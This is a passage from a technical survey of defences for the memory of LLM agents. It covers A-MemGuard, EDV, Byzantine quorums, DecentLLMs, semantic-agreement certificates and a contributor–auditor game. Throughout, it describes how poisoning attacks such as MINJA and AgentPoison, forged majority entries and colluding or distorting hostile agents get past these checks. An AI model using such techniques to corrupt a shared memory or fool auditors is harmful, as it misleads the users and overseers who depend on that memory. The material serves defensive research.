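| Llama, DPR | 100 to 36.2 | 62.5 to 63.8 | 48.1 to 42.9 | 51.9 to 66.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100 to 12.8 | 76.6 to 75.1 | 28.2 to 18.0 | 71.1 to 77.3 |
| Llama, REALM | 100 to 6.4 | 48.9 to 39.2 | 53.8 to 34.4 | 59.5 to 54.2 |

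On health records, this worked far better than the three defences it was compared with: a language model that audited entries one at a time, a small trained classifier, and a filter for improbable text. Those left the attack succeeding at least 72% of the time. *A-MemGuard*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, claims a cut of over 95%, but none of the final success rates fell by that much. The 95% figure fits an earlier stage of the attack, the retrieval of a poisoned record, which fell from 100% to about 2% or less on health records. It is unclear why the attack still changed the outcome in up to 36% of cases when poisoned records were so rarely retrieved.

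The defence reduced MINJA's average success rate over nine target words from 66.7% to 25.6% on GPT-4o-mini and from 63.3% to 23.3% on Llama. For one of those words, "patient", the attack on GPT-4o-mini still worked 70% of the time.

The effect on ordinary accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.7 points to a gain of 14.1. Checking also more than doubled the tokens (units of text) the model processed on the health-records task, from about 3,600 to 7,800. When Wei and colleagues removed both the comparison of chains and the lessons, the attack's final success against one health-records agent rose from 36.2% to 71.3%. Removing only the lessons raised it to 40.6%, so the comparison seems to account for most of the reduction in attack success. The lessons mattered more for ordinary accuracy, which fell from 63.8% to 38.3% without them.

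A-MemGuard was designed for one agent's memory, but it was also tested on a team of agents exposed to planted misinformation, where it raised task success from 80% to 95%. In a similar test, Liu and colleagues found a rise from 70.7% to 89.9%, but a plain language-model auditor did just as well, at 90.0%. Neither test involved a lasting store with many writers. In such a store, a check at retrieval protects only the agents that run it, because the false entry stays where other agents can find it.

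### Whether true entries agree with one another

A-MemGuard assumes that true entries lead to similar reasoning and false ones lead to reasoning that stands out. To support this, Wei and colleagues extracted entities and relations from harmless and malicious records in 17 kinds of application. Fewer than 1% of the links appeared in both groups. This suggests that malicious records differ from harmless ones, but a consensus also requires harmless records to resemble each other. Two sets of harmless records might overlap just as little, because links extracted from free text are rarely worded the same way twice.

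Later tests suggest this is a real weakness. *MAFIA* (2026) ran A-MemGuard's official code with GPT-5.4-mini on health records. A-MemGuard caught 72% to 81% of the poisoned entries that the agent retrieved, but also flagged 41% to 48% of the harmless ones. In a much smaller test, *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) found that A-MemGuard caught seven of 14 poisoned entries and blocked eight of ten harmless ones.

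Pan and colleagues adapted the method to their benchmark, which lacks the retrieval and planning steps the method was built around. Their version flagged clean histories more often than poisoned ones in all four kinds of attack where it could compare records. The gap was widest for true records that the agent applied too broadly, where the method flagged 46.5% of records in the clean condition and 17.9% in the poisoned one. They suggest that valid but varied experiences lead to different lines of reasoning, while poisoned histories can be perfectly consistent.

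The adapted defence lowered the average attack success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Flash only from 58.8% to 50.6%. Most of that reduction came from one kind of attack, which changes the order in which the agent learns from its records. On Claude Sonnet 5, the success rate of attacks using fabricated evidence rose from 19.1% to 30.7%.

Other results are more favourable, although they come from developers of rival defences. Liu and colleagues found that A-MemGuard reduced AgentPoison's final success rate on StrategyQA from 60% to 7% with GPT-5.4-mini, but only from 80% to 62% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With GPT-5.4-mini, the rate fell from 100% to 65.2% on one set of health records and from 100% to 12.1% on another. A-MemGuard reduced MINJA's success rate with Haiku to 3.2% or less on all three tasks.

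*SMSR* (2026) reports that only 3.8% of attacks with a single planted entry got past an A-MemGuard-style check in 450 trials. This version of the check compared an answer based on memory with one from the model's own knowledge, and returned the model's own answer if they differed. It did well partly because the questions were about a company's internal policies, which were outside the model's knowledge, so the check always flagged the planted answer. It might well flag an answer based on a true policy for the same reason.

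### When the true entry is the outlier

Return to customer 118, who has moved from Leeds to Bristol. Suppose several agents have since copied an old version of her address into their notes, and the dispatch agent retrieves these four entries:

1. Account summary: customer 118 lives in Leeds.
2. Delivery note: send customer 118's parcels to Leeds.
3. Billing check: customer 118's address confirmed as Leeds.
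4. Email from customer 118: she has moved to Bristol.

The first three entries each produce a chain that ends with a parcel going to Leeds, and the fourth produces one that ends with it going to Bristol. The judge writes a consensus plan for Leeds and marks the Bristol chain as inconsistent. Checking the chains for safety doesn't help, because sending a parcel to either city is safe. The agent now sees only the three false entries. Without the defence, it would also have seen the customer's email, and it might have realised that the email is better evidence than three copies of an old record.

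The system then stores the Bristol chain as a lesson. If an agent later plans to send a parcel to Bristol, the system may retrieve that lesson and warn the agent not to repeat the supposed mistake. The defence therefore preserves the error and makes the correction harder to accept.

Wei and colleagues explicitly assume that most entries in memory are harmless. This is not quite enough, because the comparison covers only the entries the agent retrieves, and attackers write entries to match the queries they target. When Pan and colleagues tested an agent that retrieved two records at a time, forged records filled 83.5% of the retrieval slots.

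In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested A-MemGuard against an attack that makes forged entries the majority. On a health-records task, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials on each of three models, with or without the defence. On two other tasks, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 52% to 46% and from 48% to 38%.

Retrieving more entries helps only if most of them are true. Suppose each retrieved entry is false with probability *f*, independently of the others. The probability that false entries form a majority of *k* is

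Σ C(k, i) fⁱ (1 − f)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than k/2

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* entries from *k*. If *f* is 0.1, going from four entries to eight cuts this probability from 0.37% to 0.04%. If *f* is 0.6, the same change raises it from 48% to 59%. Wei and colleagues saw the favourable case: the attack's final success fell from 42.1% with two retrieved entries to 4.3% with eight. In the example, the Leeds entries are not even independent, since all three come from one old record. Provenance would reveal that, but A-MemGuard counts each entry's chain separately.

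### EDV: checking a lesson against what happened

If most stored entries may be wrong, it makes sense to compare a new entry with something outside the memory. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Self-Reflection* with EDV (Execute–Distill–Verify), which reviews lessons from past tasks before they enter memory.

They worry about what they call the Self-Confirmation Trap, in which an agent makes a mistake, reflects on it, and stores a lesson that reinforces the mistake. For example, an airline does not let customers pay for reservation changes with travel certificates. An agent tries to pay that way, and the system refuses. The agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again.

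In EDV, two agents running on different models each complete the same task twice without seeing each other's work. A third model compares the four records and the feedback from the environment, then drafts lessons that state when they apply. The first two agents separately review each lesson against all this evidence, and a lesson enters memory only if both approve it. The three models were MiniMax-M2.1, Mimo-V2-Flash and GLM-4.7-FP8. None of them saw the correct answers, and nobody reran a task to test a lesson.

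Once the memory was complete, Zhu and colleagues froze it and tested a single agent using it on customer service (τ²-bench), web navigation (Mind2Web) and tool use (MMTB). The strongest competitor, RB-MaTTS, has one model attempt each task four times and draw lessons from comparing the attempts. The scores below are percentages of tasks completed, except for MMTB, which uses its own overall score.

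| Test | No memory | RB-MaTTS | EDV |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, tasks used to build the memory | 76.4 | 82.3 | 86.6 |
| τ²-bench, new tasks | 76.4 | 81.1 | 85.1 |
| Mind2Web, "Cross-Task" set | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| MMTB | 51.6 | 55.7 | 58.1 |

The result on new tasks is the most informative, because in the other tests the agent revisited the tasks its lessons came from. Zhu and colleagues also measured performance at four checkpoints as the memory grew, without changing the models' weights. EDV's score rose from 88.6% to 90.9%. The score of ReasoningBank, which learns from one attempt per task, rose from 82.5% to 83.0%, then fell to 81.5%. Four checkpoints are too few to establish a trend, but the scores fit the idea that unreviewed lessons can do harm as they accumulate.

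Human annotators judged 80% of a pool of proposed lessons from retail tasks to be correct. For every 100 such lessons, EDV would store 68, including two or three wrong ones, and discard about 14 correct ones. One reviewer model alone would have accepted 40% of the wrong lessons, and the other 32%. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have accepted 12.8% of the wrong lessons. The actual figure was 12%, so these two models showed little sign of correlated errors, though this could be luck because Zhu and colleagues do not report how many lessons were in the pool.

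On retail tasks where at least one attempt had failed, 5% of EDV's stored lessons endorsed a mistake from the original attempt, compared with 11% for RB-MaTTS and 22% when one agent reflected on its own work. The gains in task success were smaller and could be due to chance. Adding the review raised success on retail tasks from 87.1% to 88.6%, and using different models instead of three copies of the best one also raised it by 1.5 points.

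Zhu and colleagues also tested how a bad lesson affects an agent that retrieves it. In 60 runs with a lesson known to be wrong, the agent repeated the error 50% of the time. Deleting the lesson reduced this rate to 30%, and correcting it reduced the rate to 20%. A store that deletes false entries without correcting them therefore loses some of the benefit of detecting them.

EDV can still accept a false lesson if all the attempts contain the same mistake and the environment doesn't flag it. For example, a booking system may process a payment that company policy forbids. The reviewers are also the agents that did the task, so they may defend their own misunderstandings.

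EDV is closer to a shared memory than A-MemGuard is, because several agents contribute to one memory. But their roles are fixed for each task, only one agent uses the finished memory, and Zhu and colleagues assumed that every agent was honest. EDV does not appear to have been independently tested. A hostile reviewer could block every lesson by voting no. Requiring only one approval would remove that veto but let the hostile reviewer admit any false lesson the third model drafted, so no voting rule avoids both problems with only two reviewers.

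## Voting among agents when some may be hostile

With enough reviewers, a suitable quorum can stop a few hostile reviewers from blocking true entries or admitting false ones. Research on Byzantine fault tolerance, which dates from around 1980, shows how large the group and the quorum must be. The classic methods assume that computers always give the same output for the same input, but language models do not. These methods also guarantee only that the honest members agree, and honest members can agree on something false.

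### Why tolerating one hostile agent takes four

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that voting among three computers fails if one is faulty and sends different messages to the other two. Engineers had once assumed that the two good computers would outvote the faulty one.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the problem as a story. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three may be a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 reports receiving "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Because the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to obey the order he received. By the same reasoning, so does Lieutenant 2. A treacherous commander can therefore make one attack and the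 other retreat.

Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order it received, then follows the majority of the three orders it has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal one still has two true copies. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same decision. In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* traitors.

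Unforgeable signatures prevent a lieutenant from misreporting an order, but they remove this limit only if the generals can also tell when a message is missing. On the internet, a silent computer looks just like a slow one, so *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) still requires 3f + 1 computers to tolerate f faulty ones, even with signed messages.

Their system keeps a copy of the data on every computer and uses quorums to keep the copies consistent. Suppose four agents keep copies of a shared memory in this way, and one may be Byzantine, so n = 4 and f = 1. The group cannot wait for all four votes, because a Byzantine agent may never vote, so the largest quorum it can rely on is n − f = 3. Any two quorums of size *q* share at least 2q − n members, which here is two. At most one of those two is Byzantine, so at least one is honest.

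Suppose agents A, B and C vote to store Leeds as version 7 of customer 118's address. Bristol would also need three votes to be stored as version 7, including votes from at least two of A, B and C. At least one of those two is honest, and an honest agent votes only once on each version. The memory therefore cannot accept both addresses as version 7.

Three agents are not enough. With a quorum of two, the hostile agent can vote for Leeds with one partner and for Bristol with the other. With a quorum of three, it can block every update by staying silent. The two requirements are

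2q − n > f and q ≤ n − f

and together they give n > 3f. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adopts this rule for groups of AI agents and warns that a simple majority is not enough. Among five agents, for instance, two majorities of three may share only one member, which could be the hostile one. The designer must also choose *f* in advance, whereas a zero-trust design does not presume an honest majority at all.

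### The same entry everywhere, true or false

Lamport and colleagues wanted all loyal generals to adopt the same plan, and they wanted to keep a few traitors from making them adopt a bad one. They proved results about the first goal but did not try to define a bad plan. They argued that in a majority vote, a few traitors can affect the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and then neither plan can be called bad. That is reasonable for battle plans but not for facts, because if honest auditors split evenly over whether a customer lives in Leeds or Bristol, at least one side is wrong.

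Castro and Liskov's protocol has a similar limit. Its clients, the programs that send it requests, correspond to the contributors in a shared memory. If a hostile client writes garbage to a shared file, the protocol ensures that every honest computer stores the same garbage. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) recommends limiting the damage with access rights and built-in rules that no client can break. For example, a rule could require each customer to have one current address, but it would not detect a wrong address.

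Auditors can instead vote on whether an entry is true. The protocol then counts their votes correctly but doesn't make their judgements more accurate. In the classic theory, a computer is faulty only if it departs from the procedure. An auditor that reads an entry carefully and wrongly approves it has followed the procedure, but its vote does as much harm as a hostile one. With four auditors and a quorum of three, one hostile auditor can get a false entry accepted if two honest auditors wrongly approve it, and can block a true entry if one honest auditor wrongly rejects it.

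### What changes when the voters are language models

Castro and Liskov require every computer to be deterministic, always producing the same result from the same state and request. Two honest agents that read the same email might write "Customer 118 now lives in Bristol" and "Send 118's parcels to Bristol from now on". A program that compares the texts character by character would count these as different votes, although the agents agree. Either agent might also use different words on a second attempt, or even reach a different conclusion.

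Agents can try to agree on an answer through discussion, but they often fail. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these starting numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small models from 2025. Even with no hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16. The larger model succeeded 75.4% of the time when its instructions did not mention hostile agents, but 59.1% when they warned that some might be present.

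Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones. The groups agreed less often but rarely ended on an invalid result. This offers only limited reassurance, because the hostile agents were instructed to prevent agreement, and an attacker that wants a memory to accept a particular false entry would behave differently. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) comes closer to that case by testing agents that stubbornly held a position. When these agents made up a tenth of the group, they barely moved the average opinion but often prevented consensus. Among Llama agents, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero.

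Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found that agents failed to agree even where theory guarantees that some procedure would work. Agreement improved when the researchers added filters from the classic theory. It therefore seems safer to have an ordinary program run the protocol and count the votes, and to use the language models only to judge the entries.

Language models also tend to fail together. Castro and Liskov assumed that computers fail independently, and in 1999 they suggested giving each one different software, a different password and a different administrator. They later warned that copies bring little benefit when failures are strongly correlated. The 3f + 1 rule does not require failures to be independent. *SoK* (2026), a review of economic infrastructure for agents, points out that the rule already allows for coordinated faults among up to *f*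 members. But one shared mistake can affect more than *f* members at once.

### DecentLLMs: scoring the answers

DecentLLMs avoids the problem of matching texts by having agents score answers. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, designed it as an alternative to systems in which a leader agent proposes an answer and the others vote on it. A series of hostile leaders can force such a system to restart repeatedly. Such a system may also accept a mediocre answer, because agents with worse answers of their own will vote for it.

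In DecentLLMs, worker agents answer a question separately. Evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or reasons badly. For each answer, the system combines the evaluators' score vectors A₁, …, Aₙ by finding their geometric median, the point *z* that minimises

‖z − A₁‖ + ‖z − A₂‖ + … + ‖z − Aₙ‖

The evaluators' scores are combined using the geometric median, and the answer with the highest combined score wins. An extreme score affects the geometric median less than it affects an average. In one run, eight honest evaluators gave the winning answer an average of 88.8 out of 100, and a hostile one gave it 0. Averaging all nine scores would have given 78.9, but the combined score was 88.2.

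All evaluators count equally. Some other systems give more weight to confident agents, but *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises one of them for trusting agents to report their confidence honestly.

The tests used models from 2024 and 2025. The workers were small versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and the evaluators included GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. DecentLLMs chose the correct answer to 71 of 100 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 64 for voting with a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a simple majority.

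Jo and Park compared the two voting systems without running them. They assumed that a leader's answer wins if enough workers have worse ones, so they used an answer from partway down the evaluators' ranking to represent each system. With nine workers, this was the fourth-ranked answer for the two-thirds quorum and the fifth-ranked for the majority. The result therefore mainly shows that answers the evaluators ranked higher were more often correct. A more informative test would have included the answer most workers gave, or the answers of the evaluators, which were much stronger models.

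The evaluators also made large mistakes. In the run described above, one wrong answer scored 83.0 and one correct answer only 55.6. Jo and Park repeated this example with more hostile evaluators, which gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to all the others. With eight honest evaluators and six hostile ones, the system still chose a correct answer, but with seven hostile ones it chose the hostile worker's answer.

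Honest evaluators still outnumbered hostile ones at that point, eight to seven. The geometry of the median probably explains the result. When seven of 15 score vectors are identical, the median lies exactly on them unless the other eight all lie in nearly the same direction from them. Honest evaluators that find different faults in an answer produce vectors that lie in different directions, which makes them easier to outweigh.

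DecentLLMs always selects the best-scoring answer, so if every worker is wrong, it selects a wrong answer. To protect a shared memory, it would also need a rule that allows it to store nothing.

### Certifying that two wordings agree

Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tried to have a quorum certify the meaning of what agents wrote. They tested their protocol on 50 claims about climate, with eight honest agents and two hostile ones, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. Each agent gives a verdict (the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient) and explains it in its own words. The protocol then works as follows:

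1. A broadcast step gives every honest agent the same set of proposals.
2. The protocol groups the proposals by verdict and takes the largest group. If it has fewer than 2f + 1 members, which here is five, the round ends without a decision.
3. An embedding model turns each proposal in that group into a vector. The proposals count as agreeing in meaning if at least five of them lie within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of a central one, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.80.
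4. If they agree, five agents sign a record of the verdict and the group's typical vector. If they do not but the verdict has a clear lead, the agents sign the verdict alone. Otherwise the round ends without a decision.

Two groups of five among ten agents need not overlap, so this protocol does not rely on the shared honest member that protects a group of four. It relies on every honest agent applying the same fixed rules to the same proposals. Xu and colleagues separate four possible guarantees:

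| What a signed record might establish | Whether it does |
|---|---|
| Honest agents all derive the same record | Yes, if every machine computes exactly the same vectors |
| At least three honest agents signed it | Yes |
| The recorded vector is close to those of honest agents | Yes, if the program enforces the distance rule |
| The verdict is the one most honest agents gave | Usually, but not always |

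Even the last of these is about agreement with honest agents, not truth. For 14 of the 50 claims, the honest agents' most common verdict differed from the benchmark's answer.

In one round, the protocol certified a verdict that most honest agents had rejected. Five honest agents voted "insufficient" and three voted "support". The two hostile agents also voted "support", which tied the vote at five each, and the protocol's tie-breaking rule favoured "support". The five "support" proposals were similar enough to pass the distance check, so the protocol produced a valid record that depended partly on the hostile agents' votes.

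Xu and colleagues recommend requiring a lead of at least one vote, which blocks this attack. Guaranteeing that the verdict would still come first without the hostile votes requires a lead of more than *f*, because at most *f* of the leading group's votes are hostile. With two hostile agents, that means a lead of at least three votes. This stricter rule reduced the share of rounds that ended in a decision from 90% to 72%. When the hostile agents could read the honest proposals before writing their own, the share fell from 92% to 64%.

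Xu and colleagues also proved that the check on meaning doesn't make the choice of verdict any safer, because whenever enough proposals agree in meaning to guarantee the verdict, the vote count already guarantees it. The check could still be useful if it kept bad reasoning out of the record, so they tested attacks that gave the popular verdict and cited real evidence but distorted the explanation. In a pilot with ten claims, 35 of 40 such explanations got into the certified group, and all ten records contained at least one.

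A larger test with 200 attacks suggests why. Honest agents' explanations varied so much that a limit loose enough to keep 90% of their proposals, at least 0.94 radians, would also have let in the typical attack of every kind. With a limit that rejected 5% of honest proposals, the embedding check caught at most 8% of any kind of attack. A much simpler check, which compared each proposal's words with those used by most of the others, caught between 38% and 80%. But an attacker could defeat that check by using the same words to say something different, such as "She moved from Bristol to Leeds" instead of "She moved from Leeds to Bristol". Xu and colleagues did not test this.

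Restricting what agents may write helped more. In a small test, limiting answers to six words reduced the typical distance between honest proposals from 0.430 to 0.020 radians. Answers that close are almost identical, so an ordinary text comparison would do. For a shared memory, this suggests having agents vote on a short record such as (customer_118, address, Bristol) and storing their explanations separately, without treating them as approved.

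The recorded vector may also help an auditor check a later summary if a company has deleted the agents' texts but kept the signed record. The auditor compares the summary with the vector. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of faithful summaries, this comparison caught 29% of summaries with substituted reasoning, but only 10% of summaries that subtly changed the scope of a claim, for example by widening a time range. An ordinary cryptographic fingerprint of the texts caught none, because any rewording changes it completely.

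### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose five auditors vote on a false entry, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least three approve it is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The vote therefore admits about 5.8% of false entries, far fewer than a single auditor would. If the auditors always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%. If they judge as one in half of cases and independently in the other half, it is

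0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5.8% ≈ 12.9%

In this model, the correlation between any two auditors' errors is 0.5, slightly below the averages of 0.53 to 0.65 measured between models from different developers. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general version, in which a shared failure changes every agent's error rate but their errors are otherwise independent.

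Adding auditors doesn't remove the shared part. With nine auditors, a majority admits about 2.0% of false entries if mistakes are independent, but 11.0% if the auditors judge as one in half of cases. No number of auditors can bring the second figure below 10%. A larger quorum has the same limit:

| Auditors' mistakes | False entries admitted, 3 of 5 votes | False entries admitted, 4 of 5 votes |
|---|---|---|
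| Independent | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| Shared in half of cases | 12.9% | 10.3% |
| Always shared | 20% | 20% |

The larger quorum also rejects more true entries. If each auditor independently rejects 20% of true entries, a quorum of three accepts 94% of them and a quorum of four accepts 74%.

If one of the five agents is hostile and always votes the wrong way, a quorum of three admits 18% of false entries, almost as many as a single honest auditor would. A quorum of four admits only 2.7% but accepts just 41% of true entries, because all four honest auditors have to be right. Five agents are enough to tolerate one Byzantine member under the classic rule, but that rule does not account for honest members who misjudge one entry in five.

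Correlated votes can still be more accurate than a single agent's vote. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) gives the example of five independent agents that are each wrong 30% of the time. If they pool their first opinions and all adopt the majority view, their final votes are perfectly correlated, but the group is wrong only 16.3% of the time. The harm comes from mistakes that the agents share before they compare views, so a designer should measure the correlation between their first, private judgements.

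Using different models reduces only some of these shared mistakes, especially if the models rely on the same evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) notes that earlier studies found a similar problem in ordinary software. Programs written by separate teams often failed on the same inputs, because the inputs were difficult or the teams worked from the same specification.

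## A game between contributors and auditors

The voting calculations so far assumed that each auditor's error rate is fixed. In practice the rate depends partly on whether the auditor checks, which takes time and tokens. Meng and colleagues therefore describe updates to a shared memory as a "zero-trust memory game", in which contributors and auditors each pursue their own payoff. Their game shows real weaknesses in voting, but their proofs support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw, which is that votes cannot protect a shared memory and that a computed score should decide instead.

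### Players, moves and equilibrium

In each round, one agent is the contributor and the rest are auditors. The round has three steps:

1. The contributor sees the current memory and a private signal, which is its own working context (for example, an email that only it has read). It then proposes an update.
2. Each auditor sees the update, the memory and its own private signal, and votes to accept or reject.
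3. The commit rule, which counts the votes, decides whether the update gets in.

Any agent may have a private aim. A contributor might want to promote a conclusion or make a guess look certain. An auditor might want to help or block that contributor.

A player's strategy is its plan for choosing a move, and it may involve chance, such as checking one update in three at random. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could raise its own expected payoff by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs. If s* is the set of strategies and −i stands for everyone except player i, the condition is

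uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative sᵢ

An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and a game can have several. Driving on the left and on the right are both equilibria, because a driver who switches sides alone does badly in either case. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise. Meng and colleagues apply his theorem to their game and add that the game generally has more than one equilibrium. We can therefore infer little about the memory from the existence of an equilibrium, because the outcome depends on which one the agents reach.

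### The two payoffs

The contributor's payoff is the chance that the update gets in, times its influence, minus its detectability:

u_c = Pr(C = 1) × I − D

Here C = 1 means the commit rule accepts the update. I measures how much the update would change later retrieval and reasoning. D measures how plainly the update conflicts with the memory, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a modest update has a 90% chance of acceptance, an influence of 0.5 and a detectability of 0.1, giving a payoff of 0.35. A bolder update with a 60% chance, an influence of 1 and a detectability of 0.5 has a payoff of 0.1, so the contributor prefers the modest one. This result depends on the scale of influence, I, which Meng and colleagues leave open. If the bolder update had an influence of 3, its payoff would be 1.3. Even with the maximum detectability of 1, its payoff would be 0.8, so the penalty could not deter the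 contributor from choosing it.

The auditor's payoff is the update's consistency with the memory, minus the effort of checking:

uᵢ = Align − cᵢ if the auditor checks, and Align if it does not

Align runs from −1, for an update that contradicts the memory, to +1, for one that supports or extends it. Meng and colleagues measure the effort cᵢ in tokens or seconds but don't give a way to convert these into the units of Align. Without a conversion, a check that used 500 tokens would subtract 500 points, although Align is never more than 1. The examples below assume cᵢ = 0.05.

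Both payoffs depend on what the memory already holds, not on whether the update is true. If the memory records that customer 118 lives in Leeds, the true update to Bristol has high detectability and low alignment. The contributor who proposes it and the auditors who receive it both lose.

An auditor's payoff also doesn't depend on its vote. If a false update has an alignment of −0.6, an auditor that doesn't read it gets −0.6 whether it approves or rejects the update, while one that checks it and correctly rejects it gets −0.65. Auditors therefore have no reason to check anything, however small the group. Meng and colleagues first based the payoff on the state of the memory after the vote, but dropped that version as circular because an auditor's own vote affects the result. In most games, though, a player's payoff depends partly on its own move, and here that dependence would have given auditors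 a reason to vote well.

### Approval without checking

The first of the three bad equilibria is free-riding. Meng and colleagues argue that under majority rule, approving everything unread is the only "dominant-strategy equilibrium", meaning it is each auditor's best choice whatever the others do. Their stated payoff does not support this, because unread approval and unread rejection earn the same. Any combination of unread votes is therefore an equilibrium, including one in which every auditor rejects everything. Language models may well lean towards approval, but that does not follow from the payoff.

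The proof relies on a different payoff, one in which a vote matters when it decides the outcome. With an odd number *n* of auditors and a simple majority, one auditor's vote is decisive only if the others split evenly. If each of the others approves with probability *q*, independently, the probability of an even split is

p = C(n − 1, m) × qᵐ × (1 − q)ᵐ, where m = (n − 1)/2

For five auditors and *q* = 0.5, this is 6 × 0.5⁴ = 0.375. Alignment ranges from −1 to +1, so a decisive vote can change it by at most 2, and an auditor can gain at most 2p by checking. If 2p is less than the cost of checking, the auditor does better by not checking.

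| Auditors | Decisive, if others approve half the time | Most that checking could gain | Decisive, if others approve 90% of the time | Most that checking could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.049 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.273 | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.080 | 0.16 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

In large groups, the highest possible chance of a decisive vote is about √(2/(π(n − 1))). This chance falls as the group grows, so for any fixed cost there is a group size beyond which checking cannot be worth it. That part of the proof is sound, but at a cost of 0.05 the threshold is about 1,000 auditors, and the groups in Meng and colleagues' experiments had three to nine.

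They extend the claim to groups of any size on the grounds that an auditor pays for a check whether or not its vote is decisive. The extension does not follow, because a small certain cost can be worth paying for a good chance of a larger gain.

A game with a small group of auditors can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose each of five auditors receives a payoff equal to an update's alignment if the update enters the memory, and 0 if it does not. Half of all updates have an alignment of 0.6 and half have −0.6, and checking an update always reveals which kind it is. If all five auditors approve every update without checking it, no single auditor can change any result, so this is an equilibrium, and each auditor's average payoff is 0.

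There is also an equilibrium in which one auditor checks every update, two always approve and two always reject. The checking auditor's vote decides every outcome, so only good updates get in, even though the other four auditors never read them. The checking auditor earns 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 on average and would earn 0 if it stopped checking. The other four earn 0.3, and none of them can gain by changing strategy. The arrangement is fragile because a hostile agent in the checking role would control the memory.

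### Collusive approval and blanket rejection

In the second bad equilibrium, at least half of the auditors receive a side benefit λ for approving an update, whatever it says. A member of this coalition that rejects the update gives up λ. If the coalition has a vote to spare, its rejection does not even change the result. No member wants to leave, and an update with the lowest possible alignment gets in. (With an even number of auditors, the coalition needs one more member than Meng and colleagues require, since three out of six is not a majority.)

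The argument is basically right, but most of its conclusion is already in its assumptions, since agents rewarded for approving will approve. The harder questions are where λ comes from and how large a penalty would outweigh it.

The third bad equilibrium is blanket rejection. More than half of the auditors lose out when a particular contributor gains influence, so they reject all its updates unread. If one of these auditors switched to approval, the switch would either change nothing or let in an update that auditor wanted to keep out. Meng and colleagues describe this equilibrium as adversarial, but laziness or excessive caution can also produce it. If most auditors reject everything for either reason, one careful auditor cannot change the result.

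Meng and colleagues match these equilibria to three states of the memory:

| Equilibrium | Confident false entries get in | True entries stay out | Memory stays vague or nearly empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval without checking | Yes, if the contributor is confidently wrong | No | Yes, if the contributor only hedges |
| Collusive approval | Yes, if the coalition backs a false entry | Yes, if the coalition backs an agent that dismisses a true one | No |
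| Blanket rejection | No | Yes | Yes, if the other agents contribute little |

The harm each equilibrium does depends on the quality of the contributors' entries. Unread approval admits every entry, true or false, so if one proposed entry in 50 is false, 2% of the new entries will be false, which some groups could tolerate. Under blanket rejection, the memory gets nothing from the contributor, however good its updates are.

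Meng and colleagues conclude from the three equilibria that no voting rule over untrusted auditors can guarantee the integrity of a memory in the worst case. This is true, but it is equally true of any method that relies on the auditors' input, because in the worst case every auditor is hostile.

They also appeal to social choice theory, which studies how groups combine individual preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that voters can sometimes gain by misrepresenting their preferences under any reasonable rule that is not a dictatorship. But as Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) note in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, the theorem concerns choices among three or more alternatives. A vote on whether to commit an update has only two, and under majority rule a voter never gains by voting against its real preference in such a vote. This does little to protect a shared memory, because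 a hostile auditor may really prefer the false entry.

### Paying auditors to check

If auditors skip checks because they aren't rewarded for checking, an obvious remedy is to reward them. Game theorists have studied a version of this problem since the 1960s, at first for arms control. In an inspection game, one side chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to spend resources on inspecting.

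Suppose an auditor earns *r* for catching a false update and pays *c* for each check. If a share *x* of updates is false, checking pays when

x × r > c

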